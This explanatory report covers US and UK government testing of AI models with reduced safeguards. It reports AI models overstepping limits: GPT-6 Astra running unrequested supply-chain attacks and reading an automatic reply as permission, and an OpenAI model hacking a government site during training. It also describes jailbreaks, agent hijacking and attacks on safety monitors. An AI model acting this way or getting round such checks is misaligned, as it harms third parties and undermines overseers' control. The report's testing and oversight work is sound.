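# Government testing of AI models without their safeguards before release

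## Who tests AI models for the US and UK governments

The US and UK governments each run a small institute that tests advanced AI models, often before public release. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both focus mainly on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give the institutes access under voluntary agreements.

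The same developers add safeguards to their models, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. A tester may receive a model with all, some or none of its safeguards, and the model can behave very differently on the same test depending on which are in place.

### Weights and safeguards

A language model like those behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model a great deal of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. To answer a user, a computer runs the user's text through arithmetic with those weights and produces a reply one fragment at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer and can also alter it.

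OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models, while other companies let anyone download their weights. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as one of these open-weight models in June 2026.

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can put safeguards in three places. The first is the model itself, through refusal training. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests and rewards answers that decline, until the model refuses such requests on its own. This training changes the weights, so any copy of them has the same tendency to refuse, but it generally doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

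A classifier is a separate system, often a smaller model, that checks the user's messages, the main model's replies, or both, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Any weights it has are not part of the main model. It runs in the developer's service, and the developer can switch it off for a particular customer without changing the main model.

Account enforcement is also part of the service. The developer warns, suspends or bans people who misuse it. This layer depends on time and repetition. One cleverly worded request may get past a classifier, but a user who tries hundreds of variations leaves a record of the attempts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes all three layers: guardrails in the model, monitors around it and a system for banning accounts. Someone who copied the weights of such a model would get the refusal training but not the monitors or the bans.

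### What "pre-deployment" means

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public. The developer gives the institute's staff access for a limited period to run tests, and hears their findings before the launch. Both institutes did this with OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published about two weeks later, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

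"Deployment" here means public release, but a developer's own staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. Some models stay internal for a long time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. A model can also do damage before it reaches customers. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that an OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A government test timed to the public launch would come too late for such an incident.

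UK AISI has done some work on this earlier stage, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally. Testing also continues after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team combined two software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and about half of the attempts took over the computer session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

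### The UK AI Security Institute

Both governments date their institutes to November 2023, but the British one is older in practice. UK AISI published its first progress report on 7 September 2023, covering eleven weeks of work. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first publicly backed AI safety institute in the world. At the start of November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where political leaders and companies agreed that testing mattered. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco.

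Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider noted that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, which made the government a partner of a company whose models it tests.

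The new name probably changed little about the tests themselves. In May 2024, before the change, UK AISI was already reporting results on models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and on how well their safeguards worked.

Government websites differ on which department UK AISI belongs to. The institute's own website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its two directors gave the same affiliation in a letter to the prime minister that they published on 30 November 2026. The central government website places AISI in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also announced the institute's new vice-chair in September 2026, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A move between departments would explain the difference if one website has not yet been updated.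 The government continues to support the institute's work, and in October 2026 it promised an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times reported.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and dates to November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. From the start it belonged to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Its first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took office in February 2024.

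In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The American institute reached its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. OpenAI calls its arrangements with both institutes voluntary. CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's directives, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

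The first name change came in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped "Safety", but testing remained part of the center's work. Investing News Network listed its tasks: help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and examine foreign models for hidden flaws.

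A second change came in late September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order defines the new term as the same technologies the old one covered. CAISI's page at NIST now gives its official name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on that page closely follow those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the published record of its testing uses the older name, CAISI.

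The center's standing has changed more. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross, who had carried out a June 2026 executive order meant to give the government more visibility into models before release, left his post in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes clashes over how far such oversight should go.

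Associated Press also reported that CAISI had no permanent director and that its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. On 24 November the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance on how to test does not replace results, and anyone who wants to know what CAISI received from a developer, and in what condition, now depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose.

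### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

The institutes' tests answer two different questions. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the safeguards stop someone from misusing it. (UK AISI also studies whether models take harmful actions that nobody asked for, which is a further question.)

The cyber tests of o1 are an example of a capability evaluation. In these tests the model works as an agent. The testers give it a task and some software tools in a virtual environment, and it works step by step until it succeeds or reaches a step limit. NIST reported that the American team gave o1 a suite of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, and the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them privately developed, and o1 did worse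 than the best comparison model, solving 36% of the tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" against 46%. The difference in the American tests was only four challenges, and NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, so the figures are more useful as a rough measure of skill than as a ranking.

They also depended on the testers' effort. The version of o1 they received made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output, so the teams adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. NIST acknowledged that a version better adapted to using tools might have scored higher, and made no claims about other versions of o1.

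UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025 is an example of a safeguard evaluation. The testers tried to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse by finding universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response and the testers tried again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. The work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system.

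OpenAI reports that, by the end, a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and that developing one set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account first. OpenAI is also the source for UK AISI's favourable view. By its account, the layers depended on each other, since the classifiers could still be beaten and the company was counting on account enforcement to catch whoever was trying.

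Safeguards interfere with capability evaluations, although a safeguard evaluation needs them in place. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking exercise, the refusal is scored as a failure, and readers can't tell from the score whether the model could have done the exercise. They first need to know which version of the model the tester received. NIST's summary of the o1 tests did not state whether the model still had its refusal training. In May 2026 NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not say which developers or which safeguards they had removed.

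## What counts as a version without safeguards

NIST's phrase about reduced or removed safeguards could describe at least seven different arrangements. Some change the model's weights, while others change only the service that runs the model. A developer can do either without the other. For example, it can put a model that never refuses requests behind a strict classifier, or remove the classifier from a model that still refuses on its own.

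### Versions of the model

Pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes this as the stage meant to bring the assistant's behaviour into line with the company's written values.

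Refusal training normally happens in post-training, so a base model has had none. It also hasn't been trained to follow instructions, which makes it awkward to use in most capability evaluations. A base model may still be restricted, because the developer may have left dangerous subjects out of its training text. If the relevant virology papers were left out, for example, switching off a safeguard later won't supply the missing knowledge. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists excluded topics among the facts that a developer could share with testers.

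Developers don't always use the term "base model" strictly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers could first develop attacks against "base models" and then refine them against stronger defences. Anthropic probably meant the finished assistant without its classifiers, because the attacks are jailbreaks and a base model in the strict sense has no trained refusals to get past.

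A helpful-only model has gone through post-training, but without the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests. It follows instructions as the public version does, so testers can give it a long task and see how far it gets. The term describes only the model's weights, so a separate classifier could still be checking every message and blocking answers the model produces.

The label "helpful-only" is also imprecise about the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors released in September, defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, while OpenAI described its own helpful-only variants as having "certain guardrails removed". These descriptions could refer to nearly the same kind of model or to quite different ones. A model can also still refuse requests without refusal training. Anthropic observed that its helpful-only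 model occasionally refused, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or had both harmful and legitimate uses.

### Changes to the service around the model

A developer can also keep the released weights, including their refusal training, and switch off the classifiers. How much this changes the results depends on what the classifiers do with a request they flag. When Fable 5's newer classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations because the classifiers catch most hacking tasks. A tester who left them on would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

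"Classifiers off" can also mean that only some classifiers are off. Fable 5 launched with two sets. The older set, which Anthropic had used on all its recent leading models, covers chemical and biological weapons. The new set covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in general, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and work that would speed up the development of leading AI models. If a tester switched off only the new biology classifier, the older set would still be on.

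Testers who receive a model before launch may get a prototype that lacks some safeguards because the developer hasn't finished them, even if nobody meant to expose the model's full abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given government testers prototypes like this. A successful attack shows a weakness in the prototype, but whether that weakness reached the public depends on what the developer changed afterwards.

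Suspending account enforcement changes less than the other arrangements. The model still refuses requests and the classifiers still block answers, but a tester can set off hundreds of warnings without losing the account. This helps a safeguard evaluation, because testers can study the remaining layers for as long as they need, but it does almost nothing for a capability evaluation, because the classifiers still block the same answers. Separately, Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how many requests a customer may send can leave a tester with too few results for a statistically significant finding.

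### Access that lets testers remove safeguards themselves

A developer can also give testers the means to remove safeguards themselves. With fine-tuning access, testers start with the ordinary model, which is still trained to refuse, and supply examples that the developer's computers use to train it further. If the examples show harmful requests with full answers, the training can weaken the refusals. The resulting model depends on the testers' examples, skill and time, and on whether the developer screens the examples.

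A copy of the weights comes with only one safeguard, the refusal training, and testers can fine-tune the model in any way they like. Government testers would have a copy of an OpenAI or Anthropic model only if the company let the weights leave its servers.

Who removed the safeguards affects how to interpret a test's results. If the developer supplied a helpful-only model, it removed the safeguards itself and can be asked how. If testers removed them by fine-tuning and the model still performed badly, the cause may be that the fine-tuning damaged the model or didn't remove all its refusals.

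### The case of Mythos 5

The seventh arrangement is a product with looser limits for customers the developer has vetted. Mythos 5 is the best-documented example, and it is easy to mistake for a model with no safeguards.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights under two names. Fable 5 went to the general public with the classifiers described above. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The announcement calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so two customers could both be using "Mythos 5" with opposite sets of safeguards. Anthropic also required users of both products, including vetted users, to let it keep all their traffic for 30 days,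 partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the system card describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards inconsistently. One passage says the model has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, while another says it "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". The second description can't be literally true, because the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. Anthropic probably meant that it ran those evaluations without the classifiers that restrict Fable 5.1.

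Anthropic's choice of model for its own biology tests also suggests that Mythos 5.1 still had safeguards. Refusals could lower scores both when experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and in automated tests on known biological weapons. For several of those results, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version, which it would have had no reason to do if Mythos 5.1 had lacked safeguards.

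A model that still refuses some requests with its classifiers off counts as a "safeguard-free version", because that broad term covers the removal of some safeguards as well as all of them. It isn't a helpful-only model, though, and a report that calls it only "unsafeguarded" will mislead readers. Whether the remaining refusals spoil a test depends on the task. Anthropic ran some of its biology evaluations on the final Mythos 5 because those evaluations were unlikely to trigger refusals. One of them asked the model to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is also useful for gene therapy. The refusal-trained model may do well on a task like this, but it won't on a request to plan the release of a pathogen.

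### Early versions of a model that later improves

Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints or snapshots, during training. A helpful-only snapshot from some weeks before the end of training is a version without safeguards by any reasonable definition, but it may not be the right model to test.

Most of the people who tested Mythos 5 for biological risk used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it hadn't directly compared this snapshot with the final model, but it expected the abilities relevant to risk to be broadly similar. That may well be right, but the tests were meant to measure those abilities. If the last weeks of training added some skill in biology, the snapshot's score would be too low by an unknown amount.

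Charnock and colleagues favour giving outside testers at least 20 business days, but they note that a model can change significantly in that time, leaving the tested version too different from the one the developer releases. The developer could check for this by running the same harmless but difficult tasks on the early snapshot and the final model, and publishing both scores. Similar scores would make the early results more believable, although they wouldn't rule out a difference confined to dangerous subjects.

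An early snapshot of a model counts as a version without safeguards, but the test results describe only that snapshot. Applying them to the released model requires a further argument, and usually only the developer has the evidence to make it.

### Removing safeguards is different from giving deeper access

Testers often ask for "deeper" access to a model. In the scheme that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026, access to a version without safeguards is near the shallow end.

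The scheme covers three things a developer can give testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access is "black-box" if testers can send text and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, but can't look inside. It is "white-box" if they can see and use the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" if they can see only part of them. The scheme combines access, information and time into three Access Levels, each of which includes the model access of the level before it. The last column below adds where removing safeguards falls.

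| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Removal of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Text in and out; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the classifiers | Minimal: for example, topics left out of training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | The developer supplies a version without refusal training and lets testers turn classifiers off |
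| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of those words, and classifier responses | Substantial: adds settings used when the model runs and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Testers can also train refusals away themselves |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds the model's internal calculations, fine-tuning with a training objective of the testers' choice, and direct access to the classifiers | Comprehensive: adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and classifier thresholds | More than 20 business days | Testers have more ways to alter the model, and can examine classifiers separately from it |

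Querying a helpful-only model is black-box access because the tester only types prompts and reads responses. This low access ranking does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Charnock and colleagues themselves mention that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack.

The opposite combination, deep access with every safeguard on, is also possible. At each step a language model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Suppose that a model's first fragment decides whether it refuses, and that the refusal has a probability of 98%. A black-box tester who sends the same request 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing only refusals (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A tester who can read the probabilities sees the remaining 2% at once, but the safeguard that produces the refusals is still in place.

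Some deep access depends on a safeguard being on. A tester can't read a classifier's responses, an item at AL2, unless the classifier is running. Account enforcement isn't in the scheme at any level, so in principle a tester could have everything in the table and still lose the account for misuse. No level includes a copy of the weights either, so someone who holds them has more access than AL3 gives. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving even white-box access either through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers or on the developer's premises.

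Charnock and colleagues based their proposed levels on public information, which may not match what companies provide in private. They accept that a developer may offer different levels on different dimensions, so a phrase like "AL1 access" is informative only if the levels for model, information and time are listed separately. For example, the table requires at least 20 business days even at AL1, but by their account UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no company appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 days.

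In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a second scale with a similar name. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. An audit could reach a high level by checking security practices and internal decisions, so readers couldn't tell from its AAL number whether the auditors had used a helpful-only model.

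### What a description has to state

To interpret a test, a reader needs to know which safeguards were off, on which version of the model, through what interface, and for how long.

The list of safeguards should cover refusal training, each classifier and account enforcement separately, including any that stayed on. Anthropic described the least protected versions it gave the two institutes as "completely unprotected", but that phrase does not make clear whether those versions had gone through refusal training. If testers removed a safeguard themselves, the description should include the method.

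"Version" means the particular snapshot of the model, including its date and how it relates to the released model. The safeguards have versions too. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's system card because it had changed how the safeguards behaved on AI development work. Tests from the first and third days could therefore give different results even if the weights were identical.

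The same safeguard can act differently depending on the interface. When one of Fable 5's newer classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's app, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The Messages API, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. An automated test could record the first outcome as a mediocre answer and the second as a failure. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may also differ. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

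The useful measure of testing time is how many working days testers had with a particular version. A three-month collaboration may include only four days with a helpful-only model.

All this fits into a couple of sentences, as in this invented example: "For eight working days in March, testers used a helpful-only version of the 2 March snapshot through the API, with all classifiers and account bans turned off and no system prompt. The released model had two more weeks of training." Such a description contains little that would help an attacker or a competitor.

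## What Anthropic and OpenAI say they gave the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that they gave government testers models with some or all safeguards removed. Those statements are general, and accounts of individual tests often leave out important details. The public record starts with two joint tests by the British and American institutes in late 2024.

### The joint tests of 2024

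In its list of publications, UK AISI dates the joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November 2024 and calls it a pre-deployment test. The entry doesn't specify which version the institutes tested or what safeguards it had. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the institutes published their results.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave more detail on OpenAI's o1, writing in the full technical report that their version "did not have the full set of mitigations" (safeguards) planned for the public release. At least one planned safeguard was therefore missing, but it isn't clear from this statement which one, and several quite different versions would fit the description.

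In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) said only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", and it left out their results. It described two safeguards carried over from earlier models: refusal training, and separate moderation models for the most extreme content. The institutes could have received a model with finished refusal training and no moderation, an early snapshot with incomplete refusal training, or a helpful-only model. The model's tool-calling and formatting errors give some support to the early snapshot, because a developer would normally fix them before release, but they aren't direct evidence about refusals.

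Testing a model without safeguards also doesn't guarantee that its score reflects its full ability. In the American cyber test, o1 solved 45% of the challenges in Cybench, which are drawn from four professional-level hacking competitions, and the best comparison model solved 35%. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and needed only one success for it to count as solved. An attempt ended in failure after 100 messages. The average success rate for a single attempt was 35% for o1 and 30% for the best comparison model. According to NIST, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

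The comparison models were versions that Anthropic and OpenAI already offered to customers. They presumably had their normal safeguards, while o1 had fewer than it would have at launch. If refusals lowered the older models' scores, part of o1's lead came from this difference in safeguards. The effect may have been small, since competition puzzles look much like ordinary security training.

The two official accounts of the British results disagree. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI put o1's score on the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks at 46%, equal to the best comparison model's, but NIST put it at 36% in its summary. NIST updated the summary in February 2025, so the lower figure may be a correction, or one of the two may be a mistake. At the easier "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% of the tasks, compared with 90% for the best comparison model. Whichever apprentice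 figure is right, o1 wasn't ahead in the British tests.

The institutes had "a limited period of access" to o1 and didn't say how many days it lasted. They first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, fixed what had gone wrong and ran the full set. Then they made more repairs on the practice tasks and ran everything again. They expected ordinary users to find more ways to improve the model's performance after release. They also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and warned that the scores might be too low as a result.

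### The two posts of 12 September 2025

On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes. Anthropic was more explicit about unprotected models, writing that it had provided models "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards".

Anthropic also supplied helpful-only variants, which it said were for measuring the models' abilities and scoring harmful output precisely. It didn't explain the second use, but testers could compare an answer jailbroken from the protected model with the helpful-only model's answer to the same request. This would help them judge whether the jailbreak had obtained dangerous help or only a vague imitation of it.

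The post discusses the two institutes together. Anthropic describes the recipients as "government red-teamers", meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, which suggests that both CAISI and UK AISI received the unprotected versions. But Anthropic didn't confirm this for each institute separately, and it didn't link any version to a model or a date. The post names Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in a different passage, which says the institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, on those models before release. So the post doesn't establish that either institute had a helpful-only Opus 4.

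Along with its models, Anthropic gave testers the scores its classifiers assigned to their messages, the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on which requests are prohibited. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

OpenAI described the two institutes' access separately. For UK AISI's work on biological misuse, which covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it listed:

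- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards;
- "helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the "selective disabling of certain mitigations and enforcement", so that testers could examine parts of the system one at a time.

OpenAI also built special configurations as the work went on, based on what UK AISI had found. It didn't say which guardrails the helpful-only variants lacked or how many days UK AISI had with any of them.

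In its account of CAISI's work, OpenAI describes CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacks on the released product, but doesn't mention helpful-only models. OpenAI also says CAISI had been evaluating the cyber, chemical and biological abilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year, but doesn't describe the versions CAISI used.

The omission is only weak evidence that CAISI had no helpful-only models from OpenAI. Most of the passage is about software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and a model that never refuses would have added little to the search for them. Such a model would have mattered for the capability tests, which OpenAI covered in a single sentence. The o1 report shows that the American institute had already worked with at least one OpenAI model that lacked some of its safeguards.

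The institutes added little to the companies' accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published the next day, confirmed that both companies had given the British institute "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but didn't mention a version without safeguards. In the US, NIST credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. For 2025, the claim that government testers had helpful-only models is therefore based only on the companies' statements. The companies had some reason to present the collaboration favourably, but no obvious reason to invent this detail.

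### Weaknesses that testers found and developers repaired

Both companies reported repairing weaknesses that the institutes found in their safeguards. Anthropic patched some individually. After one broad attack, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. It was still using another finding to make improvements when it published the post. After UK AISI's reports, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further.

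UK AISI's testers found some of these weaknesses more easily because they could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have neither advantage, so the number of weaknesses found is a poor guide to how exposed the public product was. The findings are better evidence that testing a partly disabled system can lead to fixes in the complete one.

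Some evidence from outside the companies suggests that safeguards improved. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that UK AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, which it described as roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The announcement doesn't attribute the improvement to particular companies, so it doesn't show whether the repairs at Anthropic and OpenAI caused it. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

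### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

In November 2025, UK AISI published alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. These evaluations test whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

A helpful-only model would usually be the wrong choice for an alignment evaluation. The training that teaches a model to refuse also affects how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so a model without it would act differently from the one customers use. Switching off classifiers doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

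The next major test, which UK AISI reported in April 2026, measured the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When testers gave it access to a network and directed it to attack, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and found and exploited weaknesses without help. The institute estimated that this work would take human professionals days. After these pre-deployment tests, UK AISI received a newer snapshot, which did better and was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. Published results for "Mythos Preview" therefore come from at least two snapshots, and the difference between them supports the earlier warning against treating an early snapshot as the final model.

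Without a description of a model's safeguards, its failures are harder to interpret than its successes, because a failure could be a refusal. Mythos Preview completed the attacks in these tests, so whatever safeguards it had, refusals can't have hidden much of its skill on those tasks. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model to complete a multi-stage attack on the institute's simulated company network, which had no active defences.

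UK AISI was more specific about the OpenAI model that followed, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran with cyber classifiers off in a July 2026 evaluation. It disclosed this when it reported that some agents in the evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in the same evaluation, but UK AISI's statement about missing classifiers covers only the OpenAI model. Mythos 5's biology tests used a helpful-only snapshot, but that doesn't establish which version UK AISI had for this evaluation.

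### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at what the company calls the Critical level of cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clearly describes what one private tester, SecureBio, received. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had a pre-release version, a helpful-only version for biology, and two versions with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off. OpenAI says Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days of access, two of them with high-volume access. The card's section on UK AISI's alignment tests gives neither the version nor the length of access.

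OpenAI's own biology results show how much such details can matter. Astra scored 48% on a test of finding and correcting errors in laboratory procedures, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals, so the first figure alone would understate what the model knew. SecureBio made a similar correction by leaving out the questions Astra refused. SecureBio's highest virology scores came from the ordinary pre-release version, while some of its results on longer biology tasks came from the helpful-only one.

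A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. OpenAI tried one on three new tests, based on unpublished laboratory data, in which the model had to predict the behaviour of proteins or viruses. It scored slightly better than Astra's main result on two tests and slightly worse on the third. All of these scores were on the safe side of OpenAI's provisional limits.

UK AISI's main test of Astra was about behaviour. The institute based it on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within the exercise or carry out a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on outside software that other people depend on. Other language models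 simulated the result of every action Astra took, so it could not reach any real systems.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the tested version as a pre-release model with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local targets.

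OpenAI had given lower numbers in the system card. It said Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions were clearer. Neither source explains the difference between 12% and 29.2%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card, so the later figure may come from new or revised runs. The two figures may also count different things.

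Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Switching off the classifiers made sense for this test because they exist to block this kind of activity. Leaving them on would have mixed what Astra tried to do with whether a classifier caught it. The published description doesn't establish that Astra lacked refusal training. Astra most likely had that training, since UK AISI wanted to know how the model OpenAI was about to release would behave.

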